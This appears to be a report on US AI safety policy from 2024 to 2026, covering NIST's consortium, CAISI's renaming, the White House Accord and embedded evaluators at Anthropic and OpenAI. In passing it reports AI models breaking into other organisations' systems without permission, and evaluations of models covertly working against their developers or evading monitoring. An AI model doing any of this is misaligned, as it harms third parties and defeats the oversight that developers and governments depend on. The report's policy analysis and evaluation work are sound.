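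Membership was a modest distinction. The roughly 200 founding members included BP, Pfizer, the New York Public Library, the state of Kansas and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids. Any organisation with something relevant to contribute could apply, and VentureBeat reported a membership fee of $1,000 a year. But joining was not quite automatic. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) says that more than 600 organisations sent letters of interest, and membership eventually reached about 280.

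The institute also asked for comments on its drafts. The most important draft for evaluators was NIST AI 800-1, voluntary guidance on how companies should stop people from misusing powerful models. METR suggested more detail on elicitation and on making safeguards robust, according to PulseAugur's *METR suggests NIST expand guidance on AI misuse risk for foundation models*. RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* asked for more specific advice on bounty programmes, threat profiles and risk thresholds. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, GovAI's response by Schuett, Williams and colleagues, followed two earlier submissions to NIST that year.

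Citations are somewhat better evidence of standing than comments, which anyone can send. NIST cited GovAI several times in the draft itself, and a hostile senator complained about it.

In August, NIST (2024) announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave the institute direct access to the models, so it no longer needed an evaluator to get access, although it might still have wanted one's expertise. Joint testing would have been the best evidence that the institute relied on evaluators, but it is unclear whether METR or Apollo ever tested a model alongside it.

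### Senator Cruz and the foreign agents law

Ted Cruz cited several of these ordinary dealings with government as evidence of wrongdoing. On 21 November 2024, shortly after an election that put him in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, he wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about GovAI, an AI policy research group that began at Oxford University in 2018. Cruz argued that GovAI should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which covers people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign principal, such as a foreign government.

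In the letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz's evidence was that GovAI had sent comments to federal agencies, spoken at a Senate forum on AI, met policymakers in Washington and joined the institute's consortium. GovAI was also hosting a conference in San Francisco that week with the British institute. METR had sent comments and joined the consortium too. Apollo, which began in London, had also joined the consortium, and it presented a paper at the conference Cruz was complaining about. If his theory had succeeded against GovAI, Apollo would have had good reason to seek legal advice.

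Cruz showed that GovAI was foreign and that it tried to influence American policy. The law also requires that a group act for a foreign principal, either under its direction or with its money. As evidence of this, Cruz mentioned only GovAI's research with the British institute and the shared conference, not any instruction or payment from the British government. He also confused the roles of principal and agent, calling GovAI the "principal of a foreign agent" and then saying that it had to register, which is the agent's duty.

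Cruz's press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), described his letter as a request for a Justice Department investigation. In the letter, Cruz only asked the department to send him documents by 12 December to help with his own investigation. GovAI said that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. The Justice Department did not immediately respond to FedScoop, and it is unclear whether it ever answered Cruz. GovAI kept its place in the consortium and was still listed in October 2026.

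Cruz had attacked Open Philanthropy in his September letter to RAND, but this time he mentioned neither it nor effective altruism. He accused GovAI of caring about "left-wing social policy" because it listed unemployment and inequality among AI's risks, and he devoted much of the letter to censorship. He thought officials who talked about AI safety wanted to control what Americans could say and read. That is a poor description of tests for biological weapons or hacking, but NIST had given his argument some support by publishing guidance that covered misinformation and hate speech. Censorship was the theme common to both letters, and the Trump administration returned to it when explaining why it changed the institute.

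### January to May 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, which removed the basis for requiring companies to report their safety tests to the government. Critics had traced that requirement to RAND. EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a reprint of a March Wired article, notes that Trump's own order left the institute in place while calling for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

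In February Vice President JD Vance led an American delegation to an international AI summit in Paris that included nobody from the institute. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said there. The United States then refused to sign the summit's declaration on responsible AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Britain didn't sign it either, and renamed its own institute days later.

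Vance's speech is the clearest statement of the new administration's attitude from these months, and it was bad news for anyone who wanted Washington to take the risk of losing control of AI seriously. But the word "safety" also covered work on bias, misinformation and deepfakes, which Republicans disliked at least as much as work on loss of control.

By then Kelly had left the institute and Locascio had left NIST, so neither body had a permanent head. On 20 February Fortune (2025) covered reports of coming layoffs. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned against "thoughtlessly crippling the only office protecting us against catastrophe". A week later, Axios' *Congress pumps the brakes on AI policy work* (2025) described NIST employees as "bracing for firings", particularly at the institute and in the offices handling the CHIPS Act, which subsidises American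 chip factories. By March, NIST had lost dozens of staff to cuts by Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency.

It is unclear how many of them came from the institute. Christiano also left, since he had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation by late 2026, but it is unclear when or why. The wider cuts are hard to blame on hostility to effective altruism, because the same campaign hit the Department of Education and the people handing out money for chip factories.

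At his confirmation hearing, Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, praised NIST's scientists and their understanding of AI, and he did not sound as if he wanted to close the institute. He wanted a "light-touch model" in which America set standards that other countries would follow, as it had in cybersecurity.

In March the institute's partners received a new version of their research agreement. It dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills that NIST expected of members. It also removed work on labelling synthetic content and tracking the origin of content, and gave priority to "reducing ideological bias". Under the new agreement, one working group would develop tests to "expand America's global AI position".

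Stella Biderman, who ran the nonprofit AI lab EleutherAI, another partner of the institute, told Wired that the changes came more or less directly from the White House. She wasn't surprised that the institute had to rewrite the plan to survive. Wired could not establish whether David Sacks, Trump's new AI adviser, was involved, and noted that the new wording might not change most researchers' work. Critics of effective altruism had wanted the government to spend more time on most of the deleted subjects.

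METR was still sending comments to American agencies that month. The institute also had some support in Congress. In May John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to expand the institute's role. They argued that national security required a better understanding of China's progress in AI (House Select Committee on the CCP, *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role*, 2025).

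### From safety institute to CAISI

Lutnick announced the new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 3 June 2025, eleven days after that letter. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" for too long, and that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". He said CAISI would instead evaluate and improve American innovation while keeping commercial AI secure.

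This was an unfair description of the old institute. Companies had signed its testing agreements voluntarily, and its guidance was not binding. Lutnick also kept national security as the main reason to test models, so he was objecting to what he thought the previous administration had passed off as national security. He did not mention effective altruism, RAND, Open Philanthropy or the evaluators. His reference to censorship is much closer to Cruz's letters than to Politico's articles.

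The old mandate comes mainly from the institute's strategy of May 2024, which ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024) and Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Strategic Vision for Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (AISI)* summarise. Compared with Lutnick's list of tasks, it looks like this:

| Subject | AI Safety Institute | CAISI, from June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
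| Risks covered | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Models tested | Advanced models, to find new risks | American models and those of foreign adversaries |
| Deception by models | Part of the remit under Biden | Not listed for American models; look for covert malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems |
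| Guidance | Guidelines for assessing and reducing risks | Best practices for security, and help with voluntary industry standards |
| Dealings with companies | Voluntary testing agreements | Voluntary agreements, with CAISI as industry's main contact in government |
| Outside evaluators | Members of the consortium | Voluntary agreements with "evaluators" as well as developers |
| Other countries | Support global coordination on safety | Resist burdensome foreign rules and seek American dominance of standards |

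The biggest loss was individual rights. Public safety also disappeared as a separate heading, though many threats to it would still count as threats to national security. Testing for cyberattacks, one part of METR's work, was fully retained and arguably became more important because fewer other subjects remained.

Loss of control fared worse because the word "demonstrable" fits poorly with research on whether a future model might resist its developers. Critics of this research say that nobody has properly demonstrated the danger, so an official who took the word literally could decline to look at most of Apollo's work on scheming. But the risks on Lutnick's list were only examples, and checking a Chinese model for hidden malicious behaviour takes some of the same skills as checking an American one. Officials also kept the reference to agreements with evaluators, which they could have deleted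 if they had wanted to shut evaluators out altogether.

Opinions about the new name varied with what people had expected. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie welcomed it on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. He called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and said this reflected support from both parties and from industry. He was largely right about security testing, though anyone who had hoped for government work on fairness could reasonably disagree.

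### The AI Action Plan

In July, the administration published a national plan for AI that gave CAISI more to do. Much of the plan was about removing obstacles to the industry. For example, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends that federal AI money not go to states with "burdensome" AI regulations. It also tells NIST to remove misinformation, climate change and diversity from its framework for managing AI risk. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out that the framework did not specifically mention misinformation.

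The same plan took dangerous capabilities seriously, although Cruz had put "risks" and "safety" in quotation marks eight months earlier. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan called on CAISI to work with frontier developers to evaluate their models' national security risks, and to help cyberattack response teams prepare for incidents involving AI. It also called for NIST to assess how closely Chinese models followed the Communist Party's line. In *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan*, Charlie Bullock (2025) was particularly pleased that the White House accepted that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future".

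Evaluators had two more specific reasons to be encouraged. The plan included a section on building an "evaluations ecosystem", which would presumably involve more than one government office, and it recommended convening the consortium to develop new ways of measuring AI, as IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reported. But the plan discussed evaluations largely as a way to show that AI was reliable enough for regulated industries, and a big accounting firm is at least as well suited to that market as METR.

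### What happened to the consortium

Nearly a year passed before NIST acted on the recommendation. In June 2025 the consortium's web page still said it was not taking new applications. On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the name, called it the NIST AI Consortium, and invited more organisations to join. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described this as the first news of the consortium in some time. It added that NIST had never published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, so outsiders could not tell what the members had been doing since 2024.

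The AI Consortium at NIST may not have been doing much recently. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, said that activities would "resume in earnest" in August. NIST planned six task groups, including one on gaps in the science of evaluation and a restarted one on chemical and biological security. Those two overlap with what safety evaluators do, but none of the six is about loss of control.

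Existing members did not have to reapply, but they had to sign an amendment accepting the new aims. METR, Apollo, RAND and GovAI were all on the list that NIST updated on 20 October 2026, so they presumably signed. Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety also stayed. The list has about 190 names, down from about 280 at the consortium's peak, so membership was slightly stronger evidence of an organisation's standing than it had been in 2024. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, had joined some time after the launch.

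Several founding members with quite different concerns had gone, including the research institute Data & Society, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Leadership Conference's civil rights centre, the technology arm of the AFL-CIO union federation, and NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NIST did not explain the absences, and some of these groups may have refused to sign. The split was not entirely neat, because the National Fair Housing Alliance was still a member and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio was not. But if officials meant the amendment to remove groups with effective altruist money, it largely failed.

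Little is known about METR's and Apollo's links with CAISI in this period beyond their membership. It is unclear whether either signed one of the voluntary agreements with evaluators that Lutnick had promised, or joined any of the task groups. We can infer little from their silence, because the amended agreement restricts members to a set statement that they are collaborating with NIST to develop measurements for AI. They must get NIST's approval before publishing anything longer, such as an opinion piece.

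## Washington in 2026: government testing, company auditors and the White House Accord

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, its centre for testing AI models. Within days it replaced him with Chris Fall, a science administrator from the first Trump administration. Two years earlier, under President Biden, the department had kept Paul Christiano despite reports of a staff revolt over his ties to effective altruism.

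### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

Reporters disagree about whether Burns ever held the job. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reported for the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Burns was still being onboarded when the department chose Fall. Her article first said that he would leave CAISI, but the site changed it. SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year* describes him as a director whom the administration pushed out after four days, and the Associated Press also reported that he was hired and then fired.

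The department gave no specific reason. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction. SAN attributes the decision to Burns's ties to Anthropic, but names no source. Mitchell did not make that claim, but she wrote that his hiring would have been significant because he had come from a company at odds with the administration.

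SAN's explanation fits events at the time. Anthropic had refused to loosen its safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon effectively blacklisted the company in February, and Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". Other parts of the government were less hostile. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model available to only about 40 organisations.

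Neither article mentions effective altruism, so the reported objection was to Anthropic. The Daily Signal would have been a natural outlet for a complaint about effective altruism, since it advertises a book about a left-wing "dark money cabal" beneath its articles. Some officials may also have objected to the movement, because Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to it. But nobody has reported this, and the administration did not begin its open campaign against effective altruism until five months later.

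Burns came from AI companies, not from METR or Apollo, so his removal is only indirect evidence about evaluators. But if a former job at Anthropic was enough to rule him out, METR's staff would have trouble for the same reason, since one of them left Anthropic in 2026. Someone at Commerce did choose Burns two months after the Pentagon blacklisted his former employer, however, so officials in the administration must have disagreed.

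Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. During his three months at CAISI, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from offering Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its strongest models at the time, to foreign users. It lifted the restrictions about two weeks later. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic's statement that CAISI researchers had tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious interest in reporting this, but its account suggests that when the government restricted a frontier model, its own staff could test the safeguards and it did not need METR for that.

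Fall resigned in July. Neither Mitchell nor SAN gives a reason. SAN counted him as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year. The Commerce Department said it might name a permanent successor within weeks. In November the centre still didn't have one, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was filling in.

### CAISSI and the White House

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By early November CAISI had become CAISSI, whose last two letters stand for the new term. The 2025 renaming removed the word "safety" and came with a new list of tasks. The latest change seems to have followed from the president's choice of vocabulary, so it is little evidence of a change in the center's role.

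The centre's reporting line matters more. In November the Associated Press reported that an unnamed White House office had recently asked CAISSI officials to report to it informally. The AP's sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI. An informal arrangement is also hard to check, because there may be no order or memo.

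Critics of the arrangement feared that the White House would alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in such institutions. Others told the AP that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

CAISSI had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then, OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The AP compared the centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results.

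The government's silence makes METR's and Apollo's reports more valuable to everyone outside the executive branch, including Congress, because there is less official testing to read. It also makes it nearly impossible to tell whether the government uses their work. Official use of an evaluator's findings is the most important sign of its standing, but if CAISSI relied on a METR result in an unpublished assessment, outsiders would probably never find out.

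### Doubts about the existing evaluators

Curi reported in September that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the top AI companies. She also wrote that critics had singled out people at METR and elsewhere for their ties to effective altruism, but she did not say that any of those critics worked in the White House. Other officials were loudly attacking effective altruism that same week, so it would be surprising if nobody in the White House connected the two complaints. Still, the objection she attributed to officials is about independence from companies, and an evaluator with no effective altruist donors could face it too.

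The officials had no government replacement in mind. One told Curi that the companies had the most expertise and understood what the administration's existing voluntary framework required. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said, adding that if the companies thought the situation was so dire, they had every right to throttle their own models. The official wanted the leading companies to reach a consensus first.

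Several alternatives to the existing groups were going around:

- **Commercial firms.** Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many evaluations measure only performance and ignore how often a model writes insecure software or how much its answers vary with the prompt.
- **Rival companies.** Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models.
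- **A famous programmer.** A former Trump adviser proposed John Carmack, whom he called a "coding god".

Syphard's complaint fairly describes product benchmarks, some of which grew out of marketing, but it describes METR poorly, because METR looks for cheating as well as success. A contractor would have more staff and no effective altruist donors, but it would work for a fee, and METR refuses company money to avoid that conflict of interest. Musk's idea has the advantage that rivals know where to look for faults and want to find them. But they also want each other's secrets, and Curi reported that some people thought the plan unlikely for that sort of reason. Carmack has no lab of evaluators, and nothing in Curi's account suggests that he had agreed to build one.

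Under all of these proposals, the companies would still control access to their models. A contractor or a celebrity would need the company's permission to see an unreleased model, just as METR does. Henry Papadatos, who runs the safety nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that what the companies were doing was good but depended only on their goodwill.

### The Accord and its deadlines

Eleven days after Curi's article, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short set of voluntary safety commitments. Amodei signed for Anthropic, days after a memo had circulated in the White House that described him as a founder of the "AI-doom pipeline".

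*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the Accord calls for. The Accord included no dates, but the companies and the administration agreed on some in December.

| Layer | What it involves | Date agreed in December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from hacking other systems | Plan and timeline by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
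| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems found | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from all of the above and make sure problems get fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The clause about hacking was a response to incidents at AI companies. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also reported incidents.

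The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The text mentions that laws or regulations may eventually make sense, and it commits the companies to meet regularly about standards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) contrasted how the two sides of the September dispute saw the signing. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks said that, thanks to Trump, the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety.

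The third layer was a considerable gain for evaluators. In mid-September, embedded evaluation was Amodei's idea, and METR drew criticism because he had named it. By the end of the month, the president had signed the Accord, which asks every signatory for an outside assessment. The Accord doesn't name METR or any other group, but as Mascellino describes it, it also doesn't exclude any group because of its donors.

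Trump gave the follow-up to a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. One of his three vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "dystopian" ideology. In mid-October the Force told the companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is unclear what the Force could do to a company that failed to report an incident.

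The news outlet Semafor reported the December dates on the third of the month, and the White House published them that evening. Michael, one of the administration's harsher critics of AI safety advocates, attended the meeting that produced them and so took part in setting a deadline for outside safety audits. He may object to the movement's ideology but still want somebody to check that models don't hack the Pentagon's suppliers.

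The pledges come with dates, but they remain voluntary and nothing fixes when the auditors must finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 for work that takes two years. The AP had reported in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor compliance, and the dates only partly fill that gap.

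### Who counts as an external auditor?

In Fortune in November, Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, criticised the Accord mainly for not defining who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. The December commitments, as Stan lists them, add a date but no qualifications for assessors.

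Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls, agrees to a narrow scope for its assessment, and then writes a favourable report on those controls. Customers might take the report as an endorsement of the whole system even though it left out the biggest risks. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of business ties before the work starts, and independent review of the quality of that work. She also suggests accreditation "where appropriate".

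Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as the article discloses, so rules of this kind would probably bring it business, which is a reason to be careful with the proposed remedy. That interest doesn't affect the observation about the Accord, which anyone can check by reading the two-page document. The evaluators Schellman would compete with want much the same rules, and the AI Evaluator Forum published conditions for independence, disclosure and redaction before the Accord existed.

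The harder problem is that the third layer covers two jobs. One is to check whether a company runs the controls it says it runs, which is close to what audit firms do every day. Desai mentions a new product, from the American accountants' professional body and a company called AIUC, that combines a standard examination of a firm's security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. The other job is to judge whether the controls would catch a model that was trying to evade them. METR and Apollo have worked on this for years, but nobody yet has an accredited method. Desai more or less concedes that the jobs differ when she says that technical evaluators and assurance professionals are both necessary and that neither group is automatically qualified for everything.

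The companies may write any definition that does come. Clayton may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). American finance already works partly this way. An industry body licenses brokers and can fine them, and a regulator that Clayton used to chair supervises it. That body operates under a federal law, but the Super Intelligence Force has none to rely on. An AI version could set sensible standards for auditors, but it would let the companies being tested decide who is qualified to test them.

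Until then, each company can set its own criteria. In its published criteria, Anthropic asks for independence and expertise, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI chose

Both companies chose groups that their critics already distrusted. Anthropic announced METR's access on 15 October and mentioned the Accord in the same paragraph as its own September promise. It also named the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio as evaluators, and said it was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four groups.

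| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The risks from Anthropic's models | Six staff with employee-like access; no company veto, but some redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards; also its monitoring | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
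| Transluce at OpenAI | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers; will publish some lessons |

METR's team at Anthropic got the most generous terms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company could not veto what they published. This was an improvement, since Anthropic could have blocked METR's October review of its risk report. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, cautioned that besides access, the evaluators' expertise and tests that others can repeat also matter.

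On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic by giving embedded evaluators employee-level access, but OpenAI's actual terms were tighter. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* called its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models and read their raw chains of thought. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI also approves each member of the team and may screen them for conflicts of interest, security and confidentiality.

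The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had chosen good evaluators but had not given them the access Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord and left out Altman's stronger pledge. He found it plausible that they did fulfil the Accord. If so, the Accord let OpenAI measure itself against a vague public standard that was easier to meet than its chief executive's pledge. The Accord's supporters should take this drawback seriously, though without the Accord OpenAI might have felt less pressure to sign anything.

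Goodfire fits the word "auditor" least well. It will analyse the inside of OpenAI's models and give most of what it finds to OpenAI's own researchers to help them improve the models. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned it down. Refusing that much money is decent evidence of independence, but a firm that helps a developer repair its training and then certifies the result would be close to Desai's example.

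### Rights to publish and redact

The agreements let evaluators publish their conclusions more freely than the evidence behind them. Apollo may publish two reports, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this kind of right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the deal.

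Apollo used it quickly. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users, or whether the safeguards would detect it if they did. An evaluator that only wanted to be invited back would have had good reason not to disclose this, at least until the four months were over.

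Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it has agreed to publish results only about released models. Its public reports could therefore leave out the kind of model that people most want to know about, since the Hugging Face break-in began with agents in OpenAI's own tests. Transluce takes no payment for the pilot and will say which of its requests OpenAI refused. It hopes for broader access early in 2027.

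OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Bak-Coleman's main complaint about the Evaluator Forum's standard was that it covered only simultaneous employment, and a decent cooling-off rule would address part of that. The standard has no such rule, which is a little awkward for the evaluators because the company under test does.

### Reaching government through the companies

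Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who report to the government. Under the Accord, however, the external auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board. Transluce's complete and unredacted findings likewise go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Officials in Washington will be able to read the public version, but the published terms don't guarantee them anything more.

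On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about METR's assessment of how fast AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence from the assessment. In a letter dated 4 December, Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee either the unredacted report or the missing information, saying the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White wrote, "We accept that this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

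Her reasons may be good. METR had estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI itself accounted for most of the acceleration at Anthropic, and anyone who worries about an AI race has reason to hesitate before circulating the details of how that works. But a committee of elected legislators took METR's findings seriously enough to ask for the evidence, and a company decided whether they could see it.

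Evaluators can also reach government without going through the companies. METR and Apollo belong to NIST's consortium, and senior people from both have testified to the Senate. The government doesn't rely entirely on these evaluators either, and CAISI tested Anthropic's safeguards itself in the summer. But embedded evaluators are distinctive because they examine unreleased models and internal records, and that work now depends on companies at every stage. A company picks the evaluator, decides what it may see, and can remove evidence from what the evaluator publishes. METR has much more access than it had in 2023, and it also knows more that it cannot tell a government.

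Congress could change that more easily than the White House, which has tried to. Its committees can subpoena documents from an American company, and a subpoena is stronger than a letter from Byrne. The committees would then have to protect the documents and would need people who could understand them. The obvious candidates are the evaluators who have already seen the documents, but they have signed agreements with the companies about what they may repeat.

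The auditor deadline will show whether the other signatories follow the same pattern. Anthropic and OpenAI can name evaluators they had already announced. It is unclear whom Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX will hire, or whether the White House will accept an unpaid research group as an "external auditor". Google and Meta have worked with METR before, on its Frontier Risk Report. Nvidia mostly sells chips, so an accounting firm might suit it.

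## Did the criticism cause the change?

The evaluators' standing in Washington is mixed. METR and Apollo Research kept their places in NIST's consortium, and the White House Accord created new demand for outside evaluators. But neither has a known paid role in the US government's own testing, although other outsiders have won such work since 2025. Some White House officials also think the existing evaluators are too close to the AI companies. Critics and defenders of effective altruism might both suspect that the movement's bad reputation explains why METR and Apollo seem to have no such work.

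If the criticism caused the change, the evidence should differ from what other causes would have produced. Groups funded by effective altruists should have lost government work as the criticism spread, while similar groups without that funding kept theirs. The losses should have occurred in several agencies, and at least a few officials should have mentioned the groups' donors as a reason.

### Dislike of regulation

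An administration that mainly disliked AI regulation would have cut anything that looked like a step towards binding rules, whoever funded it, and kept voluntary tests for national security threats. The administration did roughly that in 2025, and effective altruist funding can't explain the pattern. The renamed institute lost its work on individual rights, and several civil rights and privacy groups later disappeared from the consortium, while METR, Apollo and RAND stayed.

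Dislike of regulation explains the absence of METR and Apollo less well in 2026. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's strongest models, "effectively creating a licensing regime", according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. By then the administration wanted more control over frontier models, but it gave the two groups no known role in exercising it. Either something else kept them out or they didn't seek a role.

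### The quarrel with Anthropic

If officials were punishing evaluators for their ties to Anthropic, METR should have lost more standing with government than Apollo, especially when the government's relations with Anthropic were at their worst. Officials' complaints should also have been about Anthropic's behaviour.

The complaints were mostly about Anthropic's behaviour. Axios' *They screwed us* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could get around the safeguards on Mythos and Fable. The government imposed the controls the next night. Officials said that Anthropic had known of the weakness and released the models anyway, had failed to honour an executive order on cybersecurity, and had given a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had explicitly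 approved Fable's release, and a source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix the problem.

Nobody in that account complained about evaluators or their donors. One source did say Anthropic had failed to "appreciate the ideological differences" between itself and the administration. Those differences could include effective altruism, but the source mainly complained about how the company talked to officials.

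The quarrel explains well why critics singled out METR, which Amodei had named, rather than Apollo. It explains METR's lack of government work less well, because officials kept working with Anthropic itself, and it would be strange for them to shun an evaluator for being friendly with Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported that CAISI, as the US institute was then called, had renegotiated its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to suit the Trump administration's priorities.

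### Testing inside government

A government that wanted to do its own testing, or to keep the results secret, would sign agreements directly with the companies, publish less, and have little need for outside evaluators of any kind.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements that added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it could test. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), the agreements covered models before their public release and assessments after deployment. CAISI also agreed to support AI evaluation at the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. CAISI later stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular systems performed.

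But the institute still used outsiders. In August 2025, two months after it became CAISI, NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) announced agreements with five organisations to build tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology. They were the research contractor Battelle, the consulting firm Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, Signature Science and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. CAISI also signed a research agreement, according to NIST, with OpenMined, a nonprofit that was one of the British taskforce's partners in 2023.

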